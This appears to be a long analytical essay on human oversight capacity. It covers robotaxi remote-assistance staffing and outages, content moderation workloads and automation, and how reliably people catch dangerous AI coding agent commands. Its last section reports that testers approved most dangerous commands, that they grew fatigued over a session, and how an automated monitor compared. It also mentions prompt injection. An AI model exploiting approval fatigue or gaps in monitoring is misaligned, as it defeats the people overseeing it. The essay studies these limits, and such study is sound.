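Training may limit growth too. New assistants at Pony.ai take about a month of classes and practice, then typically work under one-on-one supervision for six months. A company that doubles its fleet in a year has to start hiring well before the cars arrive, and its most experienced staff have to spend time supervising the newcomers.

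Wong also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry has six vehicles per remote worker and could reach 26 by 2035. Six is far below Waymo's 43 and Pony.ai's target of 30, possibly because the bank may have counted everyone employed rather than only those on duty. If each post takes four to five employees, six vehicles per employee would mean 24 to 30 per person on duty, and the 2035 forecast would mean 104 to 130.

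## What happens when many vehicles ask for help at once?

One remote worker can support 40 or more vehicles only if few of the vehicles need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many of Waymo's cars to request help at once that some waited at junctions for an answer, and one held up an ambulance.

### How a queue builds up

A control centre's workload is the request rate multiplied by the handling time. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. That makes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 16.7 agents constantly busy. Utilisation is this workload divided by the number of agents on duty, so with 20 agents it is 83%.

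With 17% of their time free, 20 agents might seem able to answer every car immediately. But requests arrive at random, so there may be ten in one minute and 25 in the next, and agents cannot save up the quiet minutes for the busy ones. The closer they are to full utilisation, the less spare time they have to clear one cluster of requests before another arrives. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests are independent and handling times vary randomly around one minute, gives these waits:

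| Agents on duty | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 69% | 6% | 0.5 seconds |
| 20 | 83% | 34% | 6 seconds |
| 18 | 93% | 67% | 30 seconds |
| 17 | 98% | 91% | 2 minutes 43 seconds |

Cutting the staff from 20 agents to 17 reduces labour by 15% and makes the average wait about 27 times longer. With 16 agents, requests would arrive faster than the staff could answer them.

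A sudden event can have the same effect on a well-staffed centre. If the 1,000 cars treble their requests to 3,000 an hour, 20 agents can still answer only 1,200, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, about 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait about 15 minutes. Even if requests return to normal after those ten minutes, the agents have spare capacity for only 200 an hour, so they could take up to an hour and a half to clear the backlog.

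These figures don't account for stalled cars sending no further requests. With that correction, about 230 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. If the disturbance continued, the backlog would level off at about 600 stopped cars, because the other 400 would send 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the agents can answer. By then most of the fleet would be blocking the road, and each new request would wait about half an hour. Stalled cars can also trap other robotaxis, which then need help too.

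### Why bigger fleets can need fewer agents per car

Sharing agents among many cars shortens waits. If each of the 20 agents had their own 50 cars, the average wait would be five minutes instead of six seconds, because some agents would sit idle while cars assigned to others waited. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, use the same comparison to explain pooling. Waymo's agents qualify separately for each type of request, so its pool for any one type may be smaller than its total headcount.

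Pooling also means that a larger fleet needs proportionally less spare staff. Random fluctuations grow with the square root of the workload, so doubling the workload does not double the margin needed to absorb them. The square-root staffing rule puts this as:

agents = workload + β × √workload

Here the workload is the number of people it would keep constantly busy, and β ("beta") sets how cautious the company is. At β = 1, roughly a quarter of requests have to wait. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) notes that approximations of this kind work well even for small systems. For cars that each send one one-minute request an hour, the results are:

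| Cars | Workload | Agents under the rule | Cars per agent | Utilisation | Agents needed to stay below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 3 | 33 | 56% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 16.7 | 21 | 48 | 79% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 166.7 | 180 | 56 | 93% | 239 |

The larger fleet needs fewer agents per car, and waits stay short. But its agents are busy 93% of the time, well above the 70% at which people tend to start making more mistakes. The square-root rule keeps waits short but doesn't protect agents from exhaustion. In this example, the 70% limit requires more staff than the rule once the fleet passes about 330 cars. Above that size, a company that respects the limit saves almost nothing per car by growing.

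### When requests stop being independent

The saving also depends on requests being unrelated. When one car needs help with a parked lorry, a car across town is no more likely to need help. But a blackout, a flood or a software fault affects many cars at once, and a larger fleet then produces a larger surge of requests.

*Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) finds that when demand varies more than random arrivals would, the safety margin has to grow in proportion to the workload raised to a power between 1/2 (the square-root rule) and 1. In the example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 cars raises the margin from 4 agents to 13 under the square-root rule. If demand is as variable as the model allows, the margin has to rise tenfold, to about 41. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) similarly finds that the square-root rule is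 typically overoptimistic when the true request rate is uncertain.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) modelled remote help for driverless cars. In its scenario, a car approaching something confusing simulates several versions of what might happen next and sends them to different people, so requests arrive in batches. When batches arrived more often, the number of staff needed grew less than proportionally. Traffic in Los Angeles covers about 2.1 times as many miles as traffic in Minneapolis but needed only 1.8 times as many operators. Doubling the size of each batch, however, doubled the staff required. A manager who treats batches as just a higher rate of single requests will always have too few people.

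Their batches come from one car, but the arithmetic is similar for a blackout, when many cars send requests. A company that plans from its average number of requests per hour will miss the risk, because 1,000 requests scattered over an hour produce the same average as 1,000 requests in five minutes of that hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local utility, cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo later told California's regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

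Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes waits for a remote agent to confirm that it can go. This caused no notable trouble for several hours. Waymo started bringing some cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and agents fell behind. Waymo has not explained the timing, but sunset and evening traffic are possible reasons.

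Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., tried to park its cars or call them back, and resumed service the next day. It wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog.

The 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. Some news reports and official summaries wrongly described this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

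The rest required someone to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo said its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). City records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the consequences. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a third obstructed crews arriving at the substation fire. Stalled cars also blocked public transit vehicles in at least seven places, in one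 case for 41 minutes.

Calls to Waymo's hotline also backed up because the company had too few staff. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. California law now requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

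The city probably undercounted the damage, since its staff were busy with the emergency. Delays that Waymo caused are also hard to separate from those that the blackout would have caused anyway. The 40-minute ambulance delay is much clearer evidence than the general congestion.

### Did Waymo have too few people?

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

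The timing supports him, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and in the earlier example ten minutes was enough to create a serious backlog. Waymo also had some earlier warning about its hotline. During another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

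But the number of agents may not have been the main problem. If cars had requested a check at all 7,000 dark signals, and each had taken a full minute, the 70 agents Waymo reported having on duty in February could have answered them all in 100 minutes. Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how many agents were on duty that evening. Either the requests were extremely concentrated, or much of the staff was unavailable, or cars stuck in traffic were sending many other requests.

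In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised another possibility, speculating that companies may be poor at sorting and assigning requests once these exceed capacity, which could make delays compound. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so it mattered which one an agent helped first. An agent who answered requests in order of arrival could waste time on a car that couldn't move until the one in front did.

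Software design also contributed, even if the software worked as intended. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A check that takes an agent a few seconds in a small fleet can overwhelm the control centre of a large one. I think Koopman's diagnosis is right if "operational management" includes noticing that problem before a blackout happens.

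### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said the stoppage affected at least 100 cars, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026).

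The event looks like San Francisco's, but the cause was probably different. An automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue", and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's systems was more likely, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. A July commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated as fact that the cars had lost their link to the cloud, which triggered a safety response that stopped them where they were. That is plausible but not an official finding. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

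There is no evidence that a shortage of remote staff caused the stoppage. If the link to the cars had failed, more staff could not have guided them.

Staffing may well have made the aftermath worse. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that one passenger said the system cut off his calls when he pressed the emergency button, and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Even then, rescue staff were slow to arrive. The July commentary describes a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police helped.

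Other passengers had an easier time. FintecDaily quotes one who reached an agent in little more than ten seconds, learned that there was a network fault, and got out. But City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that another agent told a reporter they knew of no widespread fault and could investigate only with a vehicle number. These accounts suggest overloaded phone lines and poor coordination, but without call records or staffing figures, nobody outside Baidu can tell how much each contributed.

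Field crews are a separate limit that remote staffing ratios leave out. If a crew needs 30 minutes to reach and move each car, ten crews need five hours to clear 100 stalled cars.

### Preparing for a surge

A company can keep more people in reserve. In the example where requests triple, the company would need 60 agents instead of 20 to bring utilisation back to 83%. Keeping the extra 40 on duty around the clock would mean employing 160 to 200 more people for an event that might happen once a year. Calling in off-duty staff is cheaper, but if they take half an hour to log in, nearly half the fleet will already have stopped. Staff who do other work in the same building, such as training or auditing, could switch to answering requests within minutes.

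Agents who serve several cities are another reserve, since a blackout in San Francisco does not knock out traffic signals in Phoenix. But when they are diverted to San Francisco, cars in Phoenix have to wait too. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents but could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED.

A company can instead reduce demand by taking cars off the road early. If every car sends three times as many requests as usual, the original 20 agents can comfortably support only about 333 of the 1,000 cars. The other two-thirds have to park, and they may need help on the way. San Francisco's records show why this has to start early. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A company could decide in advance to halt new trips when, for example, the average wait passes 30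 seconds. It would lose some fares to false alarms, and passengers would lose a way home during an emergency, but both losses seem small compared with a blocked ambulance.

Waymo's main fix lets it mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars cross dark junctions there without requesting confirmation. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Staff also get an automatic alert when such requests suddenly increase.

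This is the most scalable remedy, but it has to eliminate almost all of the extra requests. In the example, eliminating 90% of them would still leave 1,200 an hour, the most that 20 agents can handle. It also removes a human check that Waymo once thought necessary. Whether that matters depends on how often agents used to tell a car not to go. If they almost never did, the check added delay and little safety. Waymo probably has those records and could settle the question by publishing the rate.

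A blackout setting will not help much in a different kind of emergency. Koopman's example was an earthquake, which could block roads, damage mobile networks and bring out every fire engine at once. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. KQED reported that the city also wants its "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software. Waymo would not commit to that at the hearing.

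If communications fail altogether, remote staff cannot help the cars. According to the July commentary on Wuhan, a draft national standard that China completed in June 2026 would require automated cars to handle such failures on their own. Smith wants the industry's definition of a safe fallback to set a minimum standard that simply pausing in a live traffic lane would not meet. A car that can reliably pull over before it stops may still strand its passenger, but it leaves room for an ambulance to pass.

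## How much can a content moderator review?

Content moderators, who judge posts on social media, have worked at documented rates of roughly 40 to 144 items an hour. These rates were set by employers or reported by staff, without evidence that a person can judge posts well at that speed. An understaffed platform faces less immediate pressure than an understaffed robotaxi company, because a post waiting for review doesn't block an ambulance as a stopped robotaxi can. The platform can let the queue grow, give reviewers less time per post, or leave more decisions to software. Platforms have increasingly chosen software. TikTok had 41% fewer people moderating its EU content in the first half of 2026 than two years earlier.

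### How a post reaches a person

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a typical process. Software looks for copies of banned material and estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. It then removes the post, shows it to fewer people, leaves it alone or sends it to a reviewer. The review queue also includes reports from users, and posts that could cause serious harm or are spreading fast go to the front.

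Reviewers record which rule a post broke, and Meta trains its software on those labels. Users can appeal decisions, and Meta rechecks random samples of decisions by both the software and the reviewers. If the software wrongly passes a post and no user reports it, the post may never reach a person. Similarly, a robotaxi's mistake may never reach a person if the robotaxi fails to detect it.

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Nearly half of the removals were spam, and without spam the automated share falls to 66%. It varies widely by type of violation:

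| Violation | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |

People still made most of the removals that required judging context, such as whether a post was a threat or a joke. Appeals succeeded more often in the two categories where software made most of the removals. That could mean the software makes more mistakes, but users choose which removals to appeal, so the success rates don't measure accuracy directly.

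This division of labour should change how many posts a company expects a person to review. Suppose half the posts in a queue take ten seconds and half take a minute. A reviewer can review about 103 an hour. If software takes over the easy half, the same reviewer can review only 60 an hour. If the company keeps the old quota of 103, the reviewer has about 35 seconds for each post that needs a minute.

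### Items per hour

In 2020, Facebook and Instagram had about 15,000 reviewers, most of them working for contractors, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020). VentureBeat's *NYU study* reported that users and software flagged more than 3 million items a day. That comes to about 200 items a day per reviewer, or about 280 per shift if everyone works five days a week.

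Accounts from inside the industry describe a faster pace. Casey Newton (2019), in *The Trauma Floor*, described a Facebook contractor's site in Phoenix, Arizona, where a moderator judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. In a 2021 lawsuit against TikTok, the moderator Candie Frazier alleged that she worked 12-hour shifts and could spend no more than 25 seconds on a video. Assuming seven hours at the screen for the Facebook reviewers, the rates are:

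| Workforce | Documented workload | Items per hour | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook reviewers worldwide, 2020 | About 280 per shift | 40 | 90 seconds |
| Facebook contractor in Phoenix, 2019 | Up to 400 per shift | 57 | 63 seconds |
| TikTok contractor, 2021 | At most 25 seconds each | 144 | 25 seconds |

The first row is an average that assumes reviewers handled every flagged item. In the second, 400 posts at 30 seconds each would fill less than half the shift, so the remaining time presumably went to loading, harder cases and gaps between posts. The third is an allegation, and it may understate the pace, because Frazier also said that moderators watched several videos at once. Twenty-five seconds is plenty for an obviously pornographic image but too short to watch a four-minute video in which someone makes a threat near the end.

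The Phoenix site had an accuracy target of 95%, which allowed about 20 mistakes in a shift of 400 posts. Auditors checked a sample of each moderator's decisions, so the score measured agreement with the auditor. If only 5% of posts broke the rules, a moderator who approved everything would meet the target, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate need separate targets.

### The estimate of 300,000 mistakes a day

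The NYU Stern report became known for its estimate that Facebook made 300,000 moderation mistakes a day. The report multiplied the 3 million items flagged each day by a 10% error rate quoted by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Digital Content Next's *Content moderation is serious business* (2020) explains that this rate covered both harmful posts left up and harmless posts taken down.

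The estimate is crude because it applies one average to everything from spam to terrorism, and some flagged items may never have reached a person. It still gives a sense of scale, since even a 1% error rate would have meant 30,000 mistakes a day.

DT Next's *Facebook content moderators make 3 lakh blunders a day* (2020) says that Paul Barrett, who wrote the report, wanted Facebook to double the number of moderators and stop outsourcing the work. Doubling the staff would have raised the average time per item from 90 seconds to three minutes. This would help reviewers who lacked time to watch a whole video or look up a slang term, but it would help less where the rules were vague or careful reviewers would disagree.

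Facebook did not double its staff, and Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2023) still puts the number of reviewers at about 15,000. Since then, large language models have started to make decisions that once required a person, and EU law has forced platforms to publish more about their moderators.

### What the material does to reviewers

Time per item affects moderators' health as well as their accuracy, because a faster quota exposes them to more disturbing material in each shift. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a California lawsuit by former moderators over psychological harm. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to court filings from 2024. They had worked for Sama, a contractor that *Time* magazine described as a "sweatshop" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to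 Be Severely Broken*).

Moderators who join a lawsuit are not a random sample. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed 213 moderators and found that those who saw distressing content more often reported more distress and more symptoms of trauma. The link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. A single survey cannot prove that the content caused the symptoms, but the fact that symptoms increased with exposure makes it more likely.

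Outsourcing can make the harm worse. Barrett argued that moderators' peripheral status at the company kept them from getting adequate counselling and medical care. Meta says its contracts now require vendors to provide psychological support, which for some staff includes individual sessions and a 24-hour service.

There is less evidence about how the material affects moderators' decisions. Some Phoenix moderators told Newton they had come to believe conspiracy theories from the posts they reviewed, which would be a serious problem for anyone judging misinformation. Distress and exhaustion could also make people careless, but a company would have to compare error rates before and after exposure to measure the effect.

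Giving moderators one more hour of recovery time away from the queue in a seven-hour day means hiring 17% more of them to do the same work. Automation is attractive partly because it avoids this extra hiring and spares people the worst images. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the dilemma that human moderation traumatises people, while AI moderation means fewer jobs and less accountability.

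### One reviewer for a whole language

DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, what qualifications those moderators have, and what support they get. The figures count all employed moderators, whether or not they are on duty.

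In mid-2025, Meta had 635 reviewers for German, one for Maltese and none for Irish across Facebook and Instagram. The Maltese and Irish figures were the same in 2023. With one full-time reviewer, Meta has no Maltese specialist on duty for about three-quarters of the week. Estonian had three reviewers, too few to keep one post filled around the clock. Meta's previous report, as summarised by INACH, a network of organisations against online hate, listed six.

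Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language. The gap therefore mainly affects threats, insults and other posts whose wording matters.

Meta restored 24.7% of the Maltese posts that its software had removed, the highest rate for any official EU language. But the rate was almost as high for Italian (23.1%), which had 343 reviewers, and only 6.3% for Irish, which had none. A low rate could mean that the software handles a language well, or that few people appealed and nobody could read the posts. Meta cautions that some restored posts had been removed correctly and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

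X, formerly Twitter, has had few or no moderators for some much larger languages. In 2023, only one of its 2,294 moderators was proficient in Dutch, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 lists no Dutch speakers, though X had 8.4 million users in the Netherlands. Of its 1,275 moderators, 1,117 had English as their main language and one had Italian.

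*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators with the volume of posts. X had one moderator for about 92,000 Bulgarian posts a day, according to The Media Leader, and a similar number of moderators for Italian, which had 78 times as many posts. At the Phoenix rate of 400 posts a day, one person could read 0.4% of the Bulgarian posts and less than 0.01% of the Italian ones. Moderators need to see only the posts that people or software flag, but with so few moderators, moderation depends almost entirely on the flagging software.

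When X users in Italy or the Netherlands appealed against action on a post, the median wait was over 14 days, compared with under five hours in France. A shortage of moderators who speak the language cannot fully explain the differences, because German users waited almost eight days despite 69 German-speaking moderators, and Romanian users waited 1.3 hours although X listed no Romanian speakers.

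### The cuts at X, TikTok and Meta

Moderator numbers have fallen at all three companies:

| Platform and coverage | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, worldwide | 2,294 (November 2023) | 1,059 (second half of 2025) | −54% |
| TikTok, EU | 6,354 (first half of 2024) | 3,738 (first half of 2026) | −41% |
| Meta, EU | About 7,700 (March 2026 figure) | About 5,900 (first half of 2026) | −23% |

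The rows are not comparable. X's moderators review posts from everywhere, and Meta's EU figure has included thousands of Spanish and Portuguese speakers who also review posts from outside Europe. Meta changed how it counts them after 2023, so its 2023 figures can't be used as a baseline.

X's cuts began when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed around 80% of its staff. Social Media Today reported that the decline continued long after the takeover. When X later had 1,849 moderators, the publication calculated that there was one for every 297,458 users.

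TikTok has closed or reduced moderation teams in several countries. Moderators in Berlin went on strike in 2025 over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and contractors. When TikTok announced hundreds of job cuts in London that August, it said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using more technology. The Communication Workers Union objected that the AI replacing the moderators was immature. In August 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that moderators were among those losing their jobs. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported that dismissed workers were still contesting TikTok's cuts that November.

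Israel (2026) reported in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, while TikTok and Meta moved some of the work elsewhere. Despite the closures, TikTok's number of EU moderators rose by 64 in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. Counting only announced layoffs can therefore overstate the fall in staffing.

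Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors and more on AI built on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Covalen, a Meta contractor, then began consultations on up to 720 redundancies in Dublin, its second large round in six months. Unions objected to the scale and speed of the cuts, according to Outsource Accelerator.

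By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the next step as replacing 90% of review staff, but Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) describes it as AI handling 90% of tasks for certain types of content. The difference matters because the remaining 10% of tasks are likely to be the slowest. If they take five times as long as the others, they account for 36% of the original working time.

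The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs compared the large platforms' moderation teams and concluded that there was too little transparency about who moderates content and how.

### Did moderation get worse?

Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that AI moderation misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts that should stay up. Harrison Dupré reports that users also find it harder to get such mistakes corrected. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the *Guardian* passage that Heer quotes. The employees see the work directly, but they cannot see the error rate for the whole platform, and they have reason to resent the layoffs.

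When Facebook users in the EU challenged a decision to leave a post up, Meta reversed itself and removed the post 22% of the time in 2023 and 10% of the time in the first half of 2025. Reviewers may have become worse at recognising their colleagues' mistakes. The drop may also reflect Meta's relaxation of several rules in January 2025, including those on hateful conduct, which meant that some posts users reported were no longer violations. Nobody outside the company can tell from the published figures how much each explanation contributed to the drop.

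User reports are just as ambiguous. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, reports of terrorism-related content on Instagram rose by almost 38%, while reports of bullying on Facebook fell by about 30%, according to Social Media Today. Fewer reports could mean that bullying declined, the rules loosened or users gave up reporting it.

Independent researchers have better evidence about X. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey et al., 2025) found that the rate of hate speech was about 50% higher in the months after the takeover than before it. The sample ended in mid-2023. Musk had also changed the rules and restored banned accounts, so the study doesn't show how much of the increase the staff cuts caused.

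Appeals reveal many mistakes but no clear trend. According to the European Commission, EU users have appealed against 165 million decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. The total does not include harmful posts that stayed up because nobody reported them.

### Is the AI better than the people it replaces?

Platforms now have to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation. Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rules, and recall is another name for the catch rate. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for the second half of 2025:

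| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Taken at face value, YouTube's three figures imply that about 1.1% of the posts broke the rules, so software that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. A recall of 0.15% is so low that YouTube may have defined the measure differently from the others.

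TikTok's recall looks much better, but Social Media Today gives the same figure, 93.8%, for the share of TikTok's removals that were automated in that period. This suggests that TikTok counted only violations it eventually removed. If so, the figure leaves out anything that both the software and the people missed, and the true catch rate would be lower.

Even high precision leaves many mistakes at this scale. TikTok removed about 112 million items in those six months, 93.8% of them automatically. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, software took down about 2.5 million items that should have stayed up.

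Trujillo and colleagues advise caution with all these data. They found that platforms' reports often contradicted their own entries in the EU's database of individual decisions. Facebook, for example, reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

None of these figures compares the software with people doing the same task, but *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) does, using videos that advertisers might want to avoid. The human reviewers were more accurate than every model but cost more than 30 times as much as the best one. Those models are now well out of date, so the accuracy gap may have closed.

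Meta says its latest tests found that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. If people made mistakes in 10% of decisions, as Zuckerberg once estimated, the AI would make them in 8.7%. This improvement in accuracy is modest, but the systems also save a lot of labour and spare people from looking at the material.

The claim is compatible with what Meta's employees describe. Suppose that people make mistakes equally often in every language. If the AI made 20% fewer mistakes than people on nine-tenths of posts and 50% more on the remaining tenth, it would still make 13% fewer overall. That tenth could include posts in small languages, which already have the fewest reviewers to correct the software. Meta could check this by giving the same posts to its AI and to reviewers, including a random sample of posts that nobody flagged,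 and could publish the errors for each language.

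## Do people catch the harmful actions of AI agents they are asked to approve?

Most people supervising AI coding agents approve almost everything. They can often stop an action before it happens, which ought to be the strictest kind of supervision, whereas content moderators usually judge posts that are already online. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, commissioned a test in which a coding agent asked 1,053 people to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

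### Why one task produces so many requests

A coding agent works in small steps. To fix a bug, it might search the program, edit three files, run the tests, install a missing component, edit again and rerun the tests. Many of these steps are shell commands, typed instructions to the computer's operating system. A shell command can run a harmless test, but it can also delete files or send them to a stranger.

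Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every shell command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Ten rounds of editing and testing would therefore produce at least 20 requests. Users could not leave a large task running unattended, because the agent would soon stop and wait for approval.

The requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the requests show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Spending a minute checking each of 200 requests would take more than three hours.

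*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information (a few reports fell into both groups). Such reports can't show how often approval fails, because nobody writes one when approval works. But they suggest that switching approval off causes more trouble than misreading a request.

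### One dangerous command per session

In Anthropic's study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures imply this breakdown:

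| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers added very little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a few requests might do better, but the study did not test that.

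Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many routine ones. Some of the drop could also be because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, which regular breaks would not fix.

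The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful, or convinced them that the vendor would not let them do real damage.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the automated check flagged harmless requests in these sessions. It does not list the dangerous commands either, so outsiders cannot tell how obvious they were.

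Finally, Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. Willison (2026) wrote a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

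None of these limits seems large enough to reverse the result, since people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the automated check. The 13.6% figure is a less reliable estimate for experienced developers working on their own code.

### What users do with ordinary requests

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in everyday use. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were harmful, so the tester study is more informative.

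Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a lower approval rate, 93%, in March 2026, so the share of refusals more than halved over the next few months. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing.

Users are much pickier about the plans an agent presents before it starts work, rejecting 39% of them. The user reviews a plan once and mainly has to know whether it matches what they wanted. Users probably reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger.

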